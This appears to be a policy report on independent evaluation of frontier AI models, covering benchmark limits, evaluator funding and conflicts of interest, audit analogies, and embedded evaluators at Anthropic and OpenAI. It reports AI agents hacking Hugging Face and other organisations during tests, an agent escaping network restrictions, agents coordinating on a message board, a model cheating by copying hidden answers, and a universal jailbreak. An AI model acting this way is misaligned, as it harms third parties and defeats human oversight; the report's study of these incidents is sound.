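A valid result may still predict little about how a model performs in ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so a computer can score them. Most jobs involve other people, half-stated goals and years of background knowledge. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, which is less than an experienced employee could do. In follow-up work, METR found that models scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

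OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its AI agents succeeded by themselves on 46% of its research staff's tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. This implies that the agents succeed half the time on tasks of roughly two to four hours or slightly less, compared with METR's 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol on its own test tasks. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths itself, and its staff may have used models other than GPT-5.6 Sol.

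Success rates also varied widely by task, which the average does not show. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from AI developers to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He blames a selection effect, since benchmark designers favor tasks that a computer can mark, and these tend to be tidy. This seems right as far as it goes. But the developers also have an interest in how people see their models, and outsiders cannot reproduce their data the way they can rerun a benchmark.

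METR has moved some way towards Naam's position. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. But progress on tasks that a computer can check continued at its exponential pace.

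Tests can also miss dangers when they don't match how a model is used. A criminal may spend months on a problem that an evaluator studied for a week, or combine several models and tools. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a single model to a product to several interacting agents adds sources of variation. Tests of a single model could miss problems that appear only when agents work together.

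### When tests reach real systems

In 2026, some models under test got into computer systems unrelated to the test. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Outside organisations later investigated, and OpenAI published an account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in August.

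Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted external evaluations of hacking ability. In September an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during a training run. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

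Outside evaluators had to check their own work as well. METR (2026) made an initial scan of its past evaluations and found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party. It also disclosed that outsiders had attacked METR twice. In March somebody stole a key and used it to run public models at METR's expense, and in May attackers probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either case.

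Evaluators may make hacking evaluations more informative by removing a model's safeguards, giving it tools and encouraging it to succeed, but these steps also make the evaluations more dangerous. Cutting the test off from the internet reduces the danger, but a simulated network is less realistic, and a model may be more likely to identify it as a test. Suspending the evaluations eliminates the danger but leaves less evidence about the models that worry people most.

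### What the results do support

Tests work well for setting a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model completes a task, and evaluators confirm that it didn't cheat or remember the answer, it can do that task. Better elicitation may later raise the estimate of its ability but can't lower it.

Comparisons between models tend to be more reliable than the scores themselves, provided that the models attempted the same tasks with similar scaffolds and budgets. An impossible task lowers every model's score, so it has less effect on the ranking. In ErnestScribbler's analysis of METR's data, for example, the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version, even though the horizons of individual models changed much more.

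Comparisons between models fail when an error affects some models more than others. For example, only one of two developers may have trained on leaked test questions. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much more than earlier models that comparing its time horizon with theirs is risky. Evaluators can check for this problem by comparing models' cheating rates and their scores on secret questions.

Finally, tests can establish specific faults. The record of a single attempt can show that a model copied hidden answers, with no need for a confidence interval. The developer can then try to fix the fault, and the evaluators can repeat the test to see whether the fix worked. Sometimes many such records support a broader judgement. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks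 to serve long-term goals.

Estimating how often a fault will occur is much harder. OpenAI's figure of one objectionable action in 400 coding tasks comes from its own employees, who know the model well and give it a particular kind of work. The rate could be higher or lower among the public.

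## Who should evaluate, and who should pay?

A good evaluator needs technical skill, access to the model, enough staff, independence from the developer and the freedom to publish unfavourable results. Several kinds of organisation already evaluate AI models, but each lacks at least one of these. The table gives a rough comparison for late 2026.

| Evaluator | Skill | Access | Independence | Capacity | Power to publish |
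|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes (UK AISI, CAISI, EU AI Office) | Strong on hacking and weapons | Mostly voluntary before release, except in the EU | High towards developers, lower towards politicians | Over 100 technical staff at UK AISI, much less at CAISI | Their own decision, but they keep a lot secret |
| Non-profits (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce) | Deep but specialised | By agreement with the developer | No shareholders, but they need access and donors | Dozens of staff each at most | Often subject to the developer's review |
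| Commercial firms (Accenture's Faculty, Vals AI) | Varies widely | By contract or through public products | Weak if the developer is a client | Can grow fastest | Whatever the contract allows |
| Universities | Broad | Mostly public products and open weights | Usually high | Small teams, limited computing power | Strong |
| State-licensed organisations | No track record yet | Depends on the law | Depends on who chooses and pays them | No track record yet | Depends on the law |

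### Government institutes

Governments are the only evaluators that developers cannot threaten with bankruptcy. UK AISI is the best-equipped government evaluator. In early 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that it had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that CAISI had substantially fewer resources.

UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 shows how a lack of authority limits even a skilled evaluator. OpenAI released the model to the public in April 2026 and relied on safeguards to stop ordinary users from using its hacking abilities. In six hours, UK AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testers confirmed the fix, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration.

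In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the safeguards might well have worked, but objected that no British or American government tester could insist on checking, and that developers had no duty to act on a bad result.

CAISI faces the same limit, and politicians have more influence over it. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department planned to appoint Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director, then reportedly reversed the decision while he was starting the job. TNW reports that the White House's plan for a mandatory 90-day review of frontier models became a voluntary 30-day review under an unpublished framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked President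 Trump to release the framework. Outsiders cannot judge a government's evaluations without knowing what it is looking for.

The European Union's AI Office has a firmer legal position, because the AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The think tank interface also wants the Office to accredit independent evaluators, and the Office and member states to fund competitions and grants that would create more of them.

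### Non-profits, companies and universities

Beth Barnes founded METR after leaving OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations. METR had 20 employees in early 2024 (TIME, *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026 (CNBC, 2026). Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by models, had about 15 to 20 people at the start of 2026. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety.

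Funding for third-party evaluation is growing faster than its workforce. METR announced in August 2026 that donors had committed around $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The commitments may cover several years, so the figures are not quite comparable. METR also said it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. This protects it from one obvious conflict of interest, but only organisations with generous donors can afford to work unpaid.

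Commercial firms can expand by selling their services. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do the work of particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Accenture is far larger, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, was the first firm Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for this work directly. Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner and helps companies adopt Claude, so it has other business with Anthropic at stake besides the evaluation contract.

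The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Most probably cannot test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, because there are so few specialists. Some are still useful for audits. Computer security auditing, for example, is a mature trade, and developers already hire conventional firms to do it.

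Universities have the most freedom to publish but the least access. Academics seldom see a closed model before release, and they cannot match a developer's computing power. They are still a good check on other evaluators, because they don't need permission to re-examine published methods or repeat tests on open models.

The newest candidate is an independent verification organisation, a private body that a government licenses to check AI developers against safety criteria. Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposed the scheme in June 2025, and California adopted a version of it in September 2026. Licensing would not train new evaluators, so these organisations would have to recruit from the same few hundred skilled people.

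### How evaluators come to depend on developers

The company under evaluation often chooses the evaluator, pays it and decides whether to give it access. Each of these powers can make an evaluator more lenient.

If developers choose who evaluates their models, they can pick an evaluator with a reputation for being easy to work with, or none at all. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. They knew of no Chinese developer that had allowed outside testing before release.

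An evaluator paid by the developer whose models it tests can lose income by reporting honestly. For example, a firm with 30 employees that earns half its income from one developer might have to dismiss 15 people if it publishes a harsh report and loses the contract. If it softens two sentences instead, probably nobody will notice. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted.

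Evaluators who refuse payment still depend on AI companies for access. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both of the state's new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

There is some direct evidence that such worries affect reports. METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI redacted confidential information from their report. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the two groups said they had also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by the findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders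 in after future incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

In a comment on the forum post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Redwood says that losing its official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence. Even an evaluator that could survive losing its own access may hold back to protect outside evaluation in general, as long as developers take part voluntarily.

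### Donors, shares and job offers

Non-profits get most of their money from donors, some of whom have interests in AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced links between AI companies, their investors, the charities those investors fund and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organisations. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI catastrophes. Staff move between all of these groups. He asks how people would react if oil company investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies.

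The links are real, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding. METR, which appears in this network, told Anthropic in detail what was wrong with the evidence in its risk report. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe may also want harsher reports, which is a bias in the other direction. Bak-Coleman seems right that the public has to trust evaluators without being able to see their motives. That is a good reason to have evaluators with different sources of funding, since replacing all these donors with developers would be worse.

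His second post is more practical. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examined AEF-1, the Forum's standard, and found gaps in its rules on conflicts of interest:

- *Jobs.* The checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time as the evaluation. It has no question about recent jobs or pending offers. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "No".
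- *Competitors.* AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under evaluation but not by a rival, though evaluators must disclose a rival's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Neither company's announcement suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.
- *Donors.* An evaluator's donors may own stakes in AI companies without anyone having to say so.

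AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, so an honest evaluator might report all of these anyway. Bak-Coleman's link for the job talks leads to METR's own disclosures. But a general duty lets the person with the conflict decide what to disclose, and specific questions are harder to avoid.

Other fields have already tested conflict-of-interest rules that AI evaluators could copy. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. American heart associations let a guideline panelist with ties to a company or its competitor join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, an AI evaluator could let a former OpenAI employee run tests on an OpenAI model while colleagues write the conclusions. This would keep expertise that a complete ban would lose.

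### What researchers and CDT ask for

On 18 September 2026, soon after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to bring in embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter that more than 200 researchers have since signed. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, were among them. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set five conditions:

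1. Evaluators should be independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.
2. Developers should use several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to narrow redactions with a time limit.
4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that continues after a bad report.
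5. Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own senior staff doing comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories would bar developers from owning or governing an evaluator, doing other significant business with it, or making payment depend on its findings. Accenture might fail the first condition because of its other business with Anthropic. A developer could still pay an evaluator a fixed fee and hire a different one the next year if it disliked the findings. The fourth condition addresses this risk, but the signatories don't say who should provide the money.

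Many signatories run or work for evaluators, which would gain work and influence if developers agreed to embedded evaluation. Others, including Hinton and Russell, have no obvious interest of this kind. The signatories also describe embedded evaluation as an addition to public transparency and wider access for independent researchers, so they aren't asking for a monopoly.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives policymakers conditions for third-party assessment that cover more than the relationship between evaluator and developer. In it, Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva warn that a badly designed scheme could miss the most serious risks or protect companies more than people. For instance, a 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change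 employers' behavior much.

They also argue that assessment takes experts in many fields, from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety, and that assessors should examine incentives inside the company as well as its technology. They think a legal duty has a drawback, because organisations tend to do the minimum the law requires. O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, expects strong legal requirements to prevent companies from testing for show.

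A legal duty can give an evaluator access to a company that would otherwise refuse, but it does not make the evaluator honest or the company interested in the findings. Pollution audits in India provide unusually good evidence on this.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. The state approved the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories to test whether changing this arrangement would make the audits more honest.

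The researchers chose 233 of the plants at random for a reformed system, and the rest kept the old one. Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers re-measured a random sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers sent engineers to re-measure pollution at plants in both groups, so they knew roughly what the auditors should have found. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particles in the air, while the true share was 59%. Many of their readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth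 of the typical spread between plants.

This experiment is the best available evidence that dependence on the audited company can corrupt audits and that reform can help. Random assignment makes it unlikely that existing differences between the two groups of plants explain the results. The same audit firms also produced better reports under the reformed system, so incentives probably mattered more than the auditors' character. But the reform combined several changes, and the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

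AI evaluations are harder to check by repetition than these audits. An engineer who measures the particles in a chimney again can expect a similar answer, but a second evaluator of an AI model may get a different one even if neither evaluator did anything wrong, as METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate. Re-checking would therefore work best on the parts of an evaluation that leave a record, such as whether the evaluator followed its own scoring rules and reported every test it ran.

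The Gujarat plants also had to let the auditors in. Random assignment and pooled payment would not stop an AI developer from refusing access to an evaluator it disliked, so a voluntary scheme would probably lose part of their benefit. A bad assignment would also matter much more in AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of plants in Gujarat.

### Accountants and boiler inspectors

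Financial auditing shows what can happen when an auditor also earns a lot from selling other services to the company it audits. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset its client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

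Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and made a committee of the company's board, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB.

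The audited company still chooses and pays its auditor, and the quality of audits remains uneven. The PCAOB found significant deficiencies in about 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022 and 46% in 2023. It deliberately inspects riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. A deficiency means that the auditor lacked evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still have been correct. In 2019 KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, paid a $50 million penalty after former PCAOB employees who had joined the firm helped it learn in advance which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect.

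The German example is more encouraging at first. Koivula and Tlaie describe a steam boiler explosion that killed one person at a brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first TÜV. TÜV organisations now inspect many things, such as vehicles and medical devices. The original association may have worked well because it also insured the boilers, so a careless inspection could cost its members money. Most AI evaluators lose little except reputation if they approve a dangerous model.

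The later record is more mixed. In 2018, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary certified that a dam at an iron mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, was stable. The mining company Vale owned the dam and had hired the inspectors. The dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. Brazilian prosecutors charged employees of both companies, and TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility.

### Pooled money and assigned evaluators

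Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at $10 million to $50 million in 2025. Developers could easily afford this. Five companies would together raise $50 million to $250 million a year. The low end of that range is less than METR's recent commitments, and the high end is several times UK AISI's budget.

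The proposed fund would also set standards for evaluators, rotate them after a fixed period, and give them a protected way to report interference. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, which the developers control, would provide the initial money. This is a reasonable way to start quickly, but voluntary contributors could threaten to leave. Even so, a fund would make it hard for one developer to punish one evaluator, because the other developers would still be paying.

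The idea of paying for evaluations from pooled or government sources has support on several sides. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but indicated to CNBC that this was temporary. It had written in September that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious. They list insurers, regulators' funds, business customers and industry levies as possible payers, but don't recommend any of them yet because there is so little evidence on how each would work. Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate assessments if they can price the risk. Koivula and Tlaie doubt that insurers can easily do so for AI, because one failure could hurt many customers at once.

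Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh go further and would not let developers choose their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign audits. This proposal is the closest to what worked in Gujarat.

The fees would be opt-in, though, so a developer that expected a bad result might not participate. Garcia and Siegel Singh observe that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and conclude that Congress should give agencies a role in overseeing private evaluators. But a president who can influence an agency could also influence which evaluators it accredits, and a clearinghouse would concentrate that power.

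Purely random assignment would work badly for AI because evaluators specialise, and a biology group is the wrong choice to investigate whether a model lies. A clearinghouse could instead draw at random from the evaluators qualified for each task. Developers could object to a choice on security grounds, but someone else would decide whether the objection was valid. Some tasks would still have very few qualified evaluators. Reuters reports that developers and evaluators have discussed barring staff embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time, which would further reduce the number available.

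### Licences and an auditor of auditors

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to rely on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence that the state can revoke may help, because a lenient evaluator would risk losing it. But Gujarat's auditors also needed state approval, and most of the violations still went unreported. The threat works only if somebody checks the evaluator's work and the state is willing to revoke the licence.

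If only three organisations are licensed to test for biological dangers, the state may hesitate to revoke a licence, because the other two would have to take on all the work. The accounting industry had a similar problem after Andersen's collapse reduced the five giant firms to four. A shortage can also excuse developers from outside evaluation. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, they must use independent outside evaluators only to the extent that they can find qualified ones. Licences therefore need to come with money for training and for new organisations, as interface proposes for Europe.

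Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They suggest that, in the meantime, companies, donors and insurers fund public studies of how good existing audits are. This could begin without a new law. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the studies should take a random sample of finished evaluations, check the records and repeat what can be repeated.

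An oversight body would need staff who understand frontier models, and most such people work, or recently worked, for developers or evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction, which would make a case like KPMG's less likely. But the field has a few hundred specialists, whose knowledge of the latest models goes out of date in months, so a two-year wait would waste much of their expertise. A shorter wait for most staff would keep more specialists working in the field, with a longer wait for those who sign off on conclusions or choose which evaluations to check.

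## What happens when evaluators work inside the companies?

In an embedded evaluation, outsiders work in a developer's offices or on its internal systems for an extended period. They can follow a model through training, read records that never leave the company and ask staff to explain them. Similarly, banking regulators have long stationed examiners inside large banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider. Anthropic made this comparison when it let evaluators in, but admitted it was imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Unlike banks, AI companies currently choose their evaluators and negotiate what those evaluators may report.

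### The first exercises

AI companies began with short exercises on narrow subjects. METR's *Updates* page lists one from March 2026, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. An Anthropic employee suggested the exercise.

METR's pilot risk assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March, was much broader. METR examined whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and its unedited reasoning, along with private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, the company decided which private facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report about all four. The assessment covered each company as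 a whole, so METR could repeat it at regular intervals instead of waiting for a new model.

The companies could not veto the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the pilot without the public knowing. If a fifth company had joined and dropped out after reading an unfavourable private report, the public would have seen the same report on four companies.

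METR said that no unmarked redaction was important to its conclusions, but this also depended on its own judgment of importance. It removed some interesting supporting details without saying where. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and dropped some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the pilot's design and some of these decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

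### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, METR agreed with OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

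The agreement limited the team to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the hacking benchmark itself contribute to the behaviour?

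The first six resemble questions METR proposed in July for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The team did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone or whether its repairs were adequate. OpenAI also chose the period, which ended on 13 July, and says agents broke into more of its infrastructure after that date. The team could therefore answer every agreed question correctly and still miss a serious part of the episode.

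OpenAI gave the team free use of its models for the analysis, which METR estimated was worth about $400,000. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the unreleased model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI had shut it down.

The extra visits made a large difference. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, records of what an agent did and thought. It had found them by searching for signs of intrusion, so the sample could easily have missed agents that cooperated in other ways. After METR pointed out the limitations, OpenAI added a set of almost 1,200, chosen because the agents had used the message board where they coordinated. To check this larger collection, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that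 had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. On the third visit they also learned that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name.

The transcripts were too long for the three-person team to read, so it had AI agents do much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. METR noticed that Sol tended to accept the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. By then, more time, more people or a model it had better reason to trust would have helped the team more than further access to the evidence.

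OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the investigation's general scope and terms. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. The public got the findings but had to rely on METR's wording for some of the evidence.

METR and Redwood also each had a researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test the system that monitors the company's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. The evaluators could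 not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary and had not verified the company's claim to have fixed the weaknesses they found.

### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and committed his company to embedded evaluators as a first step. He wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" the same day, and within days OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

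Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture's Faculty six days after Amodei's essay. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR was negotiating to take part with its own money. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

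In private, the companies asked for more control than the pledges suggested. A Reuters story in The Indian Express cited two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work.

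Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and chose what to publish. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

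Reuters relied on anonymous sources for its account of the negotiations, but Anthropic's reply partly confirms it. OpenAI's account of its standard practice doesn't match the monitoring exercise it had hosted that summer, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but they cause trouble here because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a company has found a way to train models much faster, for example, the details would be useful both to its competitors and to anyone trying to judge the risk.

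### Anthropic's terms

By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible, and it published its terms a week later. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can publicly challenge them.
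- The third tier adds access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as the second.

Six METR employees work under the third tier. They have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work with its competitors, but says it will generally try to share it when the need is great enough. The team must also keep its work secret from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

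Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the withheld information. These terms are a clear improvement on the February pilot, in which a company could be left out of the report altogether.

SecureBio started in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. A trial period is reasonable for an organisation that will handle dangerous information. But SecureBio had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, and it now has to review the new one while the company decides whether to move SecureBio up a tier. Faculty's work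 is also at an early stage, and its rights are more limited than METR's.

Six people may be too few for the job. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that Anthropic's banking comparison supports a larger team, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with the internal documents that come with employee-level access. Krell has an interest in larger audits because security firms sell them, but METR's difficulty with the Hugging Face transcripts suggests he is right about the workload.

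### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and he pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denied. In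 a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, the three researchers wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

OpenAI responded the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the researchers' safety concerns had played any part in the firings and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

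NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information* reports that some of the information concerned work with an outside organisation that analyses AI models. OpenAI and the researchers therefore seem to agree that contact with evaluators was involved, but to disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule. Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not specified the information, though it may have good reasons to keep an employment matter private.

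The dismissals could harm embedded evaluation even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Other employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs, at least two of them after contact with outside evaluators, but they may not know exactly what those colleagues did wrong, so the safest response for them is to tell evaluators as little as possible. Companies could reduce this fear by writing down what staff may share and with whom, as Anthropic has done in general terms. Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That did not happen, at least not completely, because METR was one of the four organisations OpenAI chose the following month.

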